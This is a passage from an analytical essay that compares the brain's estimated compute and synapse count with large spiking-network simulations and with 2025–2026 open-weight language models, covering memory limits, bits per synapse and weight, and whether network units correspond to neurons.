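This figure, in FLOP per second of brain activity, is far above the 120 million in the example and close to the $2 \times 10^{10}$ that Carlsmith calculated for the deep network that imitates a single neuron. Scaled up to the human cortex, it too would be thousands of times above the top of Carlsmith's range.

The newest large project is in Germany, where Markus Diesmann's group at Jülich plans to simulate a network the size of the human cortex on JUPITER, a supercomputer with thousands of GPUs. In the preprint behind the project, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) report that their largest run had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of another machine, Leonardo. They present a network with 20 billion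 neurons and 100 trillion connections as an extrapolation, although Futurism wrote that the team had already demonstrated that a network of this size could run on JUPITER. To see whether bigger networks would fit, they had each of four GPUs build its share of a huge network without the rest of it, and measured the memory and time this took, but no spikes travelled through these partial networks.

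Golosio and colleagues also ran the macaque model in the table. It covers 32 visual areas of the monkey's cortex, but represents each as a patch of one square millimetre.

### Memory and messages

Arithmetic accounts for surprisingly little of the computing resources that large brain simulations need. CerebroSim sustained $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of its nodes' combined peak of $2.2 \times 10^{18}$. Lu and Zeng (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, similarly concluded that communication and memory access, rather than computation, limit the Digital Brain platform.

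Simulating a spike takes very little arithmetic but a lot of communication. When a simulated neuron fires, the program must look up thousands of target neurons, which may be on thousands of different nodes, and add a small number to each. In CerebroSim the average message was 357 bytes long. The machine's network reaches full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, and messages this short would use about 4 per cent of its capacity. Feng and colleagues therefore bundled messages that were going the same way. They also used the delays found in real nerve fibres, so that a spike due to arrive some steps later could travel while the processors did other work.

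The Digital Brain's timings support the same conclusion. When the average firing rate rose more than fourfold, from 7 to 30 spikes a second, the computing time less than doubled. Much of the computing time must therefore be independent of the number of spikes, so counting operations per arriving spike is a poor way to estimate it. Even the lowest of these firing rates is several times what real neurons have the energy to sustain, according to Lennie's calculation.

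Neuromorphic machines, whose design imitates networks of neurons, are one attempt to avoid the problem. They usually keep memory next to the processors and have special circuits for passing spikes, but they allow less freedom in what one can simulate. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) compares machines on a standard test, a model of one square millimetre of cortex with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. SpiNNaker, which is made of many small processors, was built for steps of 1 millisecond. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it first ran the model 20 times slower than real time, and it reached real time only after a reorganisation specific to that model. BrainScaleS-2, which imitates neurons with analogue circuits, has room for 131,072 synapses on a chip and would need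 more than 2,000 chips to hold the model.

Schöfmann and colleagues instead used IPUs, commercial AI chips with a lot of memory beside each processor core. Four of them ran the patch 22.7 times faster than real time, the fastest result so far. This shows that a small model can run much faster than the biological tissue it simulates when all its data is stored close to the processors. Eight chips were slower, at 15.6 times real time.

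It doesn't scale up easily, though. The model's 300 million synapses needed at least four chips. At the same density, $10^{14}$ synapses would fill about 1.3 million chips, before allowing for the traffic between them. The chips also used about 13 nanojoules for each spike delivered to a synapse. If the brain's synapses receive $10^{14}$ spikes each second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, delivering them at 13 nanojoules each would take 1.3 megawatts, compared with the 20 watts the brain uses.

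### What the brain-sized networks did

The K computer run was a test, according to Medical Xpress (2014), and the team did not set out to discover anything new about how brains work. It produced no scientific result about the brain. GeekWire quotes Anton Arkhipov, a co-author of the mouse simulation, as saying that a brain model on a supercomputer is not necessarily "complete or accurate", and that realistic models would need much more experimental data.

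Lu and colleagues tried harder to tie their network to a real brain. They scanned one of the paper's authors and used the volume of grey matter in each small cube of the scan to set the number of neurons there. They used a second kind of scan, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, to set how likely neurons in one cube were to connect to those in another. That second scan doesn't show which direction signals travel. The strengths of individual synapses were also unknown, so they assumed that the strengths for neurons of the same type in the same cube came from one distribution. They then tuned the distributions until the simulated blood-oxygen signals followed those from the scanner.

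At rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, but the researchers had adjusted the network to follow that real signal. A picture-rating task was a better test. The same person looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant they were. The researchers forced the network's main visual region to match the scan and let the activity spread from there. The simulated and real signals then had an average correlation of 0.53 across the whole brain. The researchers also fitted a formula to predict the person's ratings from his real brain activity. When they applied it to the simulated activity, its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings.

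So activity seems to spread through the network along partly realistic routes. But the network's input was a reconstruction of activity in a brain already looking at the pictures, rather than the pictures themselves, and the step from activity to rating came from outside the network. The result also doesn't depend on having 86 billion neurons. The researchers had tuned the strengths on a smaller network, and they report that larger ones with the same settings gave highly consistent scan signals.

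CerebroSim has twice as many synapses but shows even less behaviour. Feng and colleagues ran a normal version and an epileptic one, and displayed the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four cubes of the cortex. Firing was steady in the normal version and more irregular and clustered in the epileptic one. The researchers drew the synapse strengths at random and kept them fixed, because they thought too little was known about learning across the whole brain to include it.

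To save memory, the program can recreate each synapse from a random-number generator whenever a spike reaches it, using the same starting number each time, instead of storing it. In a test simulating a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. The method works because the simulated synapses are set at random, so there is no learned information to lose. A person's synapses hold what that person has learned, and no short formula could regenerate them. If knowledge lies in the connections, as the PDP researchers held, a network with 100 trillion random connections contains almost no knowledge.

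### Small models that do something

Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo presented in 2012, has only 2.5 million neurons, one for every 34,000 in the Digital Brain. Both simulations use the same general kind of neuron, called integrate-and-fire. Yet Spaun can take images of handwritten digits as input and write its answers with a simulated arm. Its eight tasks include copying a digit, recalling a list and completing a number pattern of the sort found in intelligence tests. Like people, it recalls the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

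Spaun can do more than a network tens of thousands of times larger because its connection strengths suit its tasks. Eliasmith's team decided what each group of neurons should compute, then solved for connection strengths that would make it do so. But the design came from the modellers, and Spaun can't learn an entirely new task.

One simulation of the fruit fly brain takes its connections from a real animal. In 2024 a collaboration published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, a map of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier version of the map into a network of integrate-and-fire neurons. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether that neuron excites or inhibits others. They converted the counts into voltages using one number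 for the whole brain.

This is crude, but it worked for some simple behaviour. When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to neurons that other experiments had linked to feeding, including the motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which other neurons would make that motor neuron fire. The team tested such predictions by using light to switch on neurons in living flies, and the results supported the model. The model also gave good predictions for the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae.

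Feeding and grooming follow fairly direct paths from sensation to movement, and the model did not learn or have changing internal states such as hunger, so its success on these paths is no reason to expect it to reproduce all of a fly's behavior. The model is still better evidence about size than the human-scale runs, because experimenters could prove it wrong. A simulated fly that merely walks convincingly would be weaker evidence, since a controller trained to walk could produce the same movement without a connectome.

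### What is missing

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) review how close anyone is to copying a brain properly. Arkhipov and Shiu are among the co-authors, so they are assessing some of their own work. For mammals, the team finds that hardware is limited mainly by memory and the links between processors, which the large runs also suggest. But they consider the shortage of data more fundamental.

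Progress has been fastest in mapping the wiring. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, reconstructing a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. People still have to correct the software's mistakes, which takes a great deal of labour in mammalian tissue.

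A complete wiring diagram would not be enough to simulate a brain, because most connectomes carry little information about the molecules at each synapse, which determine how strong the synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. In principle, researchers could fill the gap by recording a living brain and adjusting the model until its activity matched. But no method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers map the wiring after an animal dies, and they have rarely also recorded the same animal's brain activity while it was alive. Recordings alone are often insufficient because many different sets of synapse strengths can produce the same activity, so experimenters have to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes.

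Nobody knows how much biological detail a copy of a brain needs. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend finding out in worms, young zebrafish and flies before attempting a mammal. There has been some progress on the roundworm since Carlsmith wrote about it in 2020. Models based on its connectome, with a simulated body, now reproduce specific behaviours.

One could try to avoid the data problem by letting a brain-sized network learn its synaptic strengths, as a child does. This would require a learning rule that works at that scale, and at 65 seconds of computing per second of experience, simulating the first five years of life would take 325 years. According to Schöfmann and colleagues, learning is one reason modellers hope for simulations a hundred times faster than real time.

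The failure of the large networks to think is therefore weak evidence about how big a mind has to be. A brain-sized network with random synaptic strengths would probably do nothing intelligent even if $10^{14}$ synapses were more than enough. The failure does show that having the right number of neurons is not enough by itself, but few people who use the brain as a benchmark would claim otherwise.

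Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which need only match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which must also reproduce the inner processes that cause them. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style without containing the writer's memories. Artificial intelligence only needs to match the outputs, so the compute needed to simulate every neuron and synapse is a requirement for a faithful copy of the brain, not for intelligence. A working emulation would show that the compute used to run it is enough for intelligence, but no run has yet shown this.

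## How current AI models compare with the brain in weights and operations per second

Language models are easier to compare with people than brain simulations are, because they already do intellectual work and some developers publish the models' sizes. A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces about a word long or shorter. It uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its weights normally stay fixed throughout.

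One can compare a model's number of weights with the brain's synapses, of which there are about $10^{14}$, and the FLOP/s the model needs to generate text with Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ for the brain. The first comparison assumes that weights correspond to synapses, though the two may not really be alike.

### Published sizes

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has 128 subnetworks called experts. It uses four of them for each token, plus one that every token shares, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The total parameters of such a model determine how much memory it needs and how much it can store, while its active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token, determine how much arithmetic it does. Each active weight requires about 2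 FLOP, as in the small networks described earlier.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token | Total as a share of $10^{14}$ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | $6.4 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | $6.4 \times 10^{10}$ | 1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | $8.2 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.7% |
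| Mistral Small 4 | 2026 | 119 billion | 6 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | $9.8 \times 10^{10}$ | 1.6% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | about 1 trillion | 49 to 52 billion | about $10^{11}$ | 1% |
| Amazon Ergo | 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ | 1.1% |

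The sizes of the two DeepSeek models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI. Mistral AI published the sizes of Large 3 in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), and also published those of Small 4. The Ergo figures come from Shivam (2026), *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM are Chinese model families, and both have newer releases than those in the table.

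Sources differ slightly on how many active parameters Large 4 has. Gerke's *Large 4* gives 49 billion for the preview of October 2026, while news.at gives 52 billion, based on the documentation Mistral released with the weights at the end of that month. The 6 per cent difference is far too small to affect the comparison with the brain.

All these models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The table leaves out the most capable systems because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading models. A widely repeated estimate gives GPT-4, released in 2023, 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has never confirmed it. Any figure for a newer closed model is a guess.

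Open models, however, trail the best closed models by only about four months on average, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open software, but that figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Mozilla's own analysis of different data gives 4.4 months. So around a trillion weights seems to be enough to do roughly what the best closed models could do some months earlier, whatever size those were.

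### One model's running compute

Large 4 has about $10^{12}$ weights, or one for every hundred synapses in a brain with $10^{14}$. With 49 billion of them active, it needs

$$2 \times 4.9 \times 10^{10} \approx 10^{11} \text{ FLOP per token}$$

At 50 tokens a second, much faster than most people read, that comes to about $5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s. This is 1/200 of the $10^{15}$ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain. The model would fall short by a factor of 2 at the low end of his range, $10^{13}$ FLOP/s, and by a factor of 20,000 at the high end, $10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

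The size of the gap depends mostly on the brain estimate, especially on how many operations each spike counts as. About 5 per cent of Large 4's weights are active for any token, so at 50 tokens a second each weight is used 2.5 times a second on average. A synapse receives a spike 0.1 to 1 times a second. The brain therefore uses each connection less often than the model does, but it has a hundred times more of them. If a spike counts as only one or two FLOP, the brain does 2 to 40 times as much arithmetic as the model.

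The comparison also depends on the assumed speed of 50 tokens a second. Shivam reports that Amazon claims Ergo generates more than 400 tokens a second on the company's own chips, and 2,200 in a faster mode that only some customers can use so far.

| Model and speed | Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Compared with $10^{15}$ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4 at about the speed of human speech | 3 | $3 \times 10^{11}$ | 3,400 times less |
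| Large 4 in the example above | 50 | $5 \times 10^{12}$ | 200 times less |
| Ergo, standard | 400 | $4.4 \times 10^{13}$ | 23 times less |
| Ergo, fast mode | 2,200 | $2.4 \times 10^{14}$ | 4 times less |

It isn't clear which token speed to use in this comparison. The speed of human speech suits conversation, but current models also reason by writing long working notes before they answer, and nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a second of human thought. Comparing the compute for a whole task may be better. If the brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, one second of brain activity uses as much compute as generating about 10,000 tokens with Large 4, and ten seconds uses enough for the model to write a full-length novel.

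### What two FLOP per weight leaves out

To write a token, a model also has to look back over the text and work out which earlier tokens are relevant, a process called attention. This takes arithmetic that the count of weights misses. With ordinary attention, the extra cost per token is about

$$4 \times L \times n \times d \text{ FLOP}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ the number of tokens so far and $d$ the length of the list of numbers that represents each token in the comparison. Half of this goes on scoring the earlier tokens and half on collecting information from them. For a made-up but plausible model with 60 layers and lists of 8,000 numbers, each earlier token adds about 2 million FLOP. After 50,000 tokens, a fairly short book, attention takes as much arithmetic as Large 4's active weights do. After a million tokens it takes about 20 times as much.

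DeepSeek designed its V4 models to avoid most of this computation. They store earlier text in compressed form, and some of their layers process only selected parts of it. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the FLOP per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. V4-Pro's active weights alone account for $9.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP per token, so V3.2 must have needed at least $3.6 \times 10^{11}$, even though it had fewer active weights. Counting two FLOP per active weight would therefore have understated V3.2's compute at that length by a factor of more than three.

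Even with the twentyfold increase in the made-up example, a model like Large 4 would need only about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second, a tenth of $10^{15}$. Most conversations are also much shorter than a million tokens.

Memory is more of a constraint than arithmetic. A single V100 chip does $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, enough in theory to run twenty copies of Large 4, each writing 50 tokens a second. But at one byte per weight, the model takes up a terabyte, which would fill the memory of more than 30 of the larger V100s. According to news.at, all the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight GPUs. Unlike a brain, though, one stored set of weights can serve many people at once.

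### How much a synapse and a weight can store

Counting synapses and weights treats them as equivalent, although one might hold much more information than the other. The best-known measurement of how much a synapse holds comes from Thomas Bartol and colleagues, who in 2015 used electron microscopy to reconstruct a small piece of a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They looked for pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have had nearly the same signals from the axon and the dendrite, so any difference in their size should show how precisely the brain can set a synapse's strength.

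The pairs matched closely in size, while synapses across the whole sample varied about sixtyfold. From this, Bartol and colleagues estimated that synapses have 26 distinguishable sizes, which corresponds to $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits per synapse. Later studies by overlapping teams found about 2 bits in another part of the hippocampus, and 4.1 to 4.6 bits in the original part using a different method of analysis. All of these estimates depend on a synapse's size being a good guide to its strength.

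A synapse could hold 4.7 bits, but a brain may not be able to retrieve all of them. For example, the million on-off connections in the Willshaw memory described earlier could hold a million bits, and the memory stores about 6,900 associations. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 output units belong to a pattern takes about 78 bits, but recall produces one wrong unit on average, which reduces that by about 3. The memory therefore returns about 75 × 6,900, or 520,000 bits, which is about half a bit per connection.

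Staelin and Staelin (2011), in *Models for Neural Spike Computation and Cognition*, recovered less information, at most about 0.16 bits per synapse, from model neurons that learn in a more lifelike way. Each neuron had between 200 and 10,000 synapses, each either weak or strong, and could learn a pattern from a brief exposure, without a teacher. A later spike meant only that the neuron had probably been exposed to the pattern before. They expected real neurons, which are more complex, to do better.

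The closest measurement for language models comes from John Morris and colleagues in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025). They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As they added more strings, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised this only from about 3.5 to 3.8. Their models were hundreds of times smaller than Large 4, so applying the figure to a trillion parameters is an extrapolation.

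The space a weight takes up in a file is the nearest equivalent to the size of a synapse. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists three versions of Ergo, of 626 gigabytes, 1.17 terabytes and 2.22 terabytes. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so these versions use about 4.6, 8.5 and 16 bits per weight. The smallest figure is almost the same as Bartol's estimate for a synapse, no doubt by coincidence.

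| | Bits per connection | Connections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, from synapse size | 4.7 | $10^{14}$ | 59 terabytes |
| Ergo, smallest file | 4.6 | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 0.6 terabytes |
| Brain, if synapses store what the Staelins' model recovers | 0.16 | $10^{14}$ | 2 terabytes |
| Ergo, if it memorises as Morris's models do | 3.6 | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 0.5 terabytes |

The brain's parts could hold about 90 times as much information as a language model's, but the ratio falls to four for information that can be retrieved. The second ratio is uncertain because the figure of 0.16 bits comes from one very simple model of a neuron. Still, the smaller gap may help explain how language models, with about 1 per cent as many connections as the brain, can recall far more facts than any person. Another possible explanation is that learning leaves many of the brain's synapses largely unchanged.

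### Millidge's comparison by region

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge compared models with separate regions of the brain. He assumed 1,000 synapses per neuron and one parameter per synapse, and so estimated that the cortex, with 16 billion neurons, has the equivalent of 16 trillion parameters. He then divided these among the brain's functions according to how much of the cortex each occupies.

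| Function | Millidge's estimate | Models he had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Language (Broca's and Wernicke's areas) | 400 to 700 billion | PaLM, 540 billion; Gopher, 280 billion |
| Vision | 3 to 5 trillion | Stable Diffusion, about 1 billion |
| Hearing | 700 billion to 1 trillion | Whisper, 1 to 2 billion |
| Whole brain | 10 to 30 trillion | none |

PaLM and Gopher were Google's and DeepMind's largest language models of the time. They had about as many parameters as the brain's language areas have synapses, so if parameters and synapses are roughly equivalent, the models should have been about as good at language as people. Millidge thought this prediction was accurate to within about an order of magnitude. Vision and hearing didn't fit the pattern. The best image models were thousands of times smaller than the visual cortex but seemed much closer to human ability than that difference in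 size would suggest. He suggested that artificial networks might be more efficient at vision, or that the visual cortex might have a much harder job, such as interpreting a continuous moving scene.

The match for language depends heavily on the assumption of 1,000 synapses per neuron. The H01 sample of human cortex has about 9,400 per neuron, and the densities discussed earlier give the language areas 4 to 20 trillion synapses. By those estimates, PaLM had 7 to 37 times fewer parameters than the language areas have synapses, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model in the table of published sizes, has 2.5 to 12.5 times fewer. Millidge said he could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, so these gaps are within his margin of error, but the sizes no longer match.

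His claim that PaLM performed at a human level because it was as large as the language areas also fails. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about half as many parameters as PaLM, yet it is a much better model. It also needs only one-fortieth of the arithmetic per token, because PaLM used all of its parameters for every token. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash reasons about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 when it has time to write long notes, which is well beyond any model available in 2022. If size explained PaLM's ability, a model half as large should have performed worse. No fixed ratio of parameters to synapses can hold, because the number of parameters needed for a given ability keeps falling while the number of synapses in the language areas stays the same.

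There is less evidence for vision. Large 4 accepts both images and text, and its trillion parameters are fewer than Millidge assigned to vision alone. This is weak evidence that his figure was too high, because describing a photograph is a small part of what people do with their eyes.

### What models could do in late 2026

One common measure of a model's ability is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Mozilla puts this at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic. The tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can check the result.

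Mistral reports that Large 4 solved 18 of 19 problems within 40 minutes in a timed computer-security contest. According to Gerke, it completed 59.9 per cent of the tasks on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office work. Amazon says Ergo wrote a complete chess game, including a computer opponent, from a single request. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo beat several recent models but lost to the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies reported these results for their own products, and Gerke notes that Mistral published no direct comparison with the leading American models.

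These models also lack the basic ability to learn from their work as an employee does, because their weights stay the same from one job to the next. They can keep notes and reread them, but *DeepSeek-V4* still lists online learning, which would update a model as it works, as something to explore in future.

Size explains little of the recent progress. Mistral's previous model scored 6.3 per cent on AutomationBench. If that model was Large 3, Large 4 raised the score almost tenfold while total parameters grew by half and active parameters by a fifth. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three more weeks of training between the preview and the release raised Large 4's scores in coding and cyber defence. DeepSeek found that even before its final stages of training, V4-Flash beat the much larger V3.2 on most tests.

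V4-Flash has less than a fifth as many parameters as V4-Pro and knows fewer facts, which *DeepSeek-V4* attributes to its smaller size. V4-Flash also does worse on the hardest multi-step tasks, but it comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tests if it can write out more reasoning before answering. A model can therefore partly make up for having fewer weights on reasoning tasks by using them more often, but this won't recover facts it never stored.

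One can also estimate a task's compute from its price. Ergo averages 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task on a software test called AI SWE, according to Amazon figures reported by eTeknix. Ergo's price is $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written, so $1.41 pays for at most 1.4 million tokens. At $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, the task takes no more than about $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, excluding attention and any stored text that the system reuses at a discount. A brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would perform that many operations in 2.6 minutes. Few programmers could finish a serious software task in that time, but Ergo also fails to finish some tasks.

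### Why a small model can do so much

One explanation is that the brain figure overstates what intellectual work requires. Carlsmith estimated how much compute would be enough to match the brain, but a better method may need far less. V4-Flash is evidence for this, because it shows that the model size needed for a given level of performance can fall a long way within a few years. If today's models are still larger than necessary, there is no particular reason to expect the minimum size to be close to the brain's. However, this applies only to tasks that models can already do, and the remaining tasks may require a model as large as the brain.

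Perhaps models need less than the brain because they do less. A brain controls a body, follows a moving scene, and learns from a single conversation, and Carlsmith's range includes compute for that learning. If text-based work takes up 1 per cent of a brain, a model with 1 per cent as many weights as the brain has synapses is about the right size. But no one knows the percentage, and Carlsmith had the same problem with image classifiers. In some respects, models also do more than a person: Mistral AI claims in *Mistral Large 4* that its model is fluent in more than 160 languages. If this explanation is right, models will have to grow by a factor of ten or a hundred as they take on the rest of what people do, so a trillion weights turning out to be enough would disprove it.

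Each digital weight may also do more than a synapse does. A program that looks for edges in an image can apply the same 9 weights at 10,000 positions. The visual cortex cannot reuse a synapse at another position, so it would need 90,000 of them. Training may also use weights more efficiently than the brain uses synapses, because back-propagation calculates how each weight affected the final result, and neurons may have no equally direct method.

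But sharing weights doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. The edge detector does 90,000 multiplications whether it has 9 weights or 90,000. Weight sharing can help explain why a model has a hundred times fewer weights than the brain has synapses, but not why it uses 200 times fewer FLOP/s. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, though, there is hardly any gap in FLOP/s to explain. All three explanations may be partly right, but we are still too uncertain about the brain to tell how much each contributes.

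### Turning compute into workers

Forecasters also use the brain figure to convert a stock of computer chips into a number of human-equivalent workers. The formula is

$$N = \frac{S \times u}{B}$$

where $S$ is the total FLOP/s of the chips, $u$ the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and $B$ the FLOP/s that match one brain. Take a million chips at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip from 2023, and suppose they reach a tenth of it when they generate text. With $B$ at $10^{15}$, they equal

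$$\frac{10^{21} \times 0.1}{10^{15}} = 100{,}000 \text{ brains}$$

Chips can also run day and night. A person who works 40 hours a week is at work about a quarter of the time, so 100,000 brains running continuously would work as many hours as about 420,000 employees.

With Carlsmith's range for the brain's compute, the 100,000 could be anything from 1,000 to 10 million. Using Large 4's running compute instead gives 20 million copies, each writing 50 tokens a second. This is a better estimate of how much text the chips could produce, but it doesn't measure how many workers they could replace. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million tokens written, an hour of one copy's output costs 38 cents. At that rate, few employers would keep paying human wages for computer work if each copy could replace a skilled employee.

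A fairer conversion would be based on completed tasks. Suppose Ergo uses $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, the upper limit worked out above, to attempt a task that takes a person four hours, and that half of its attempts succeed. Each success then takes $3.2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. Spread over the person's 14,400 seconds, this is $2.2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s per human-equivalent worker, so the million chips could do the work of about 4.5 million people working continuously. The four hours and the success rate are assumptions, and someone would still have to check which attempts succeeded.

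The brain figure is useful even before a machine exists that can do the work. But it relies on the assumption that labour is interchangeable, so that enough copies can make up for anything a single copy does badly. If models can do four fifths of a project and people have to do the rest, even unlimited copies will make the project only five times faster.

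## Whether units and weights correspond to neurons and synapses

Comparing a model's trillion weights with the brain's $10^{14}$ synapses makes sense only if a weight does roughly what a synapse does. The PDP researchers never committed to that assumption. They even left open what a unit stands for, and the number of units in a brain depends on the answer.

### Three readings of a unit

In many PDP models, a unit's activation varies smoothly, for example between 0 and 1, whereas a neuron sends all-or-nothing spikes. In *Open Questions About Computation in Cerebral Cortex*, a chapter of the second PDP volume, Sejnowski (1987) gives three ways to relate activations to spikes.

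A unit's activation could represent a neuron's average firing rate, so that one unit corresponds to one neuron. Most estimates of brain size assume this, but signalling by average firing rate is too slow. Sejnowski quotes David Marr, a vision theorist, who calculated that a neuron needs at least 50 milliseconds to signal a number to an accuracy of one part in ten, because it has to fire up to ten times. At that speed, half a second allows only ten steps, instead of the hundred in the hundred-step argument.

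A unit could instead correspond to a group of neurons, and its activation to the share of them that fire in a short interval. If 5 of 100 neurons fire within 5 milliseconds, the activation is 0.05, and the next group can use that number immediately. A unit could also correspond to a single dendritic branch that combines its inputs non-linearly, an idea that later experiments on dendrites have made more plausible.

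Suppose that a group has 100 neurons and that a neuron has 50 branches. Both numbers are only illustrations. With 16 billion neurons and $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ synapses, the cortex then has the following size as a network:

| What a unit is | Units | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| A group of 100 neurons | 160 million | $1.5 \times 10^{10}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ |
| A neuron | 16 billion | $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ |
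| A dendritic branch | 800 billion | $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ |

The number of units varies by a factor of 5,000, depending on whether a unit is a branch of a neuron or a group of neurons. Treating branches as units hardly changes the number of weights, because each synapse still sits on one branch, and linking the branches to their cell bodies adds only about half a per cent. Treating groups as units could reduce the number of weights a great deal. If every neuron in one group of 100 connects to every neuron in another, 100 × 100 = 10,000 synapses correspond to one weight. If all of a group's synapses lead to different groups, none of them can be merged. The cortex is presumably somewhere between these extremes.

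Sejnowski considered the question about dendrites fundamental, because computation inside neurons would greatly raise estimates of what a given number of them can do. But he thought this computation would be limited, because dendritic branches form a tree and can't connect to one another freely, and using them fully would generally require very precise wiring and timing.

Sejnowski's chapter also gives a reason to doubt that all the synapses counted under a microscope work. Experimenters cut one of the three nerves that serve a monkey's hand. Most of the cortex that had responded to that part of the hand stopped responding, but in most monkeys small islands of it immediately began to respond to neighbouring areas of skin. New connections could hardly have grown that fast, so the favoured explanation was that the synapses already existed but had no visible effect. Sejnowski asked what fraction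 of the synapses that anatomists can see actually work, and nobody knew. Artificial networks also contain many weights close to zero, so silent synapses distort the comparison only if they make up a larger share of the brain's synapses than near-zero weights do of a network's weights.

### A level above neurons

Some researchers thought it was a mistake to look for neurons in these models at all. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued that connectionist models, which include PDP networks, describe the mind at a "subconceptual" level. This level lies below the concepts that people use consciously, such as "dog", and above neurons.

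He compared the networks with the cortex. Both have many continuously varying quantities that interact in complex ways, and both keep their knowledge in connections that can change. But the units and connections in a network have no position in space. In the cortex, neurons connect densely to their neighbours, and where a synapse sits on a dendrite strongly affects how its signal combines with others. The cortex also uses many kinds of signal, while a typical network uses one.

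Smolensky even doubted that a connection should stand for a synapse. He thought signals combine more simply between neurons than within a single dendritic tree, so he suggested that one connection might represent all the contacts one neuron makes on another's dendritic tree. By itself, this changes the number of connections little, because few pairs of neurons in the H01 sample shared many synapses.

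A higher-level model doesn't need the same number of parts as the thing it describes. A weather forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and tracks the temperature and pressure in each. The right number of boxes depends on how detailed the forecast has to be, and counting the molecules in the air wouldn't help determine it. If Smolensky was right, counting neurons may be just as unhelpful for estimating how many units thinking requires.

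He also thought that neuroscience mostly supplied the wrong kind of data for building models of thought. It described how the brain is put together but gave little information about which quantities matter or how they change over time. He compared this to modelling the solar system with plenty of data on the planets' coloured bands but no knowledge of Newton's laws. Counts of neurons and synapses are this kind of structural data.

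Smolensky noticed that researchers were designing networks based more on mathematics and less on the brain. The transformer, which most current language models use, continued that trend.

### Shared weights and attention

A transformer that reads a page of 1,000 tokens applies the same weights at all 1,000 positions, so what it learns in training from a word at one position applies at every other. The visual cortex can't share synapses in this way, so one weight in an image model may replace many synapses.

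The argument is weaker for language. Words reach a listener one at a time, so the same synapses can process each word in turn. However, a listener has to hold earlier words in ongoing neural activity or in altered synapses, while an ordinary transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token.

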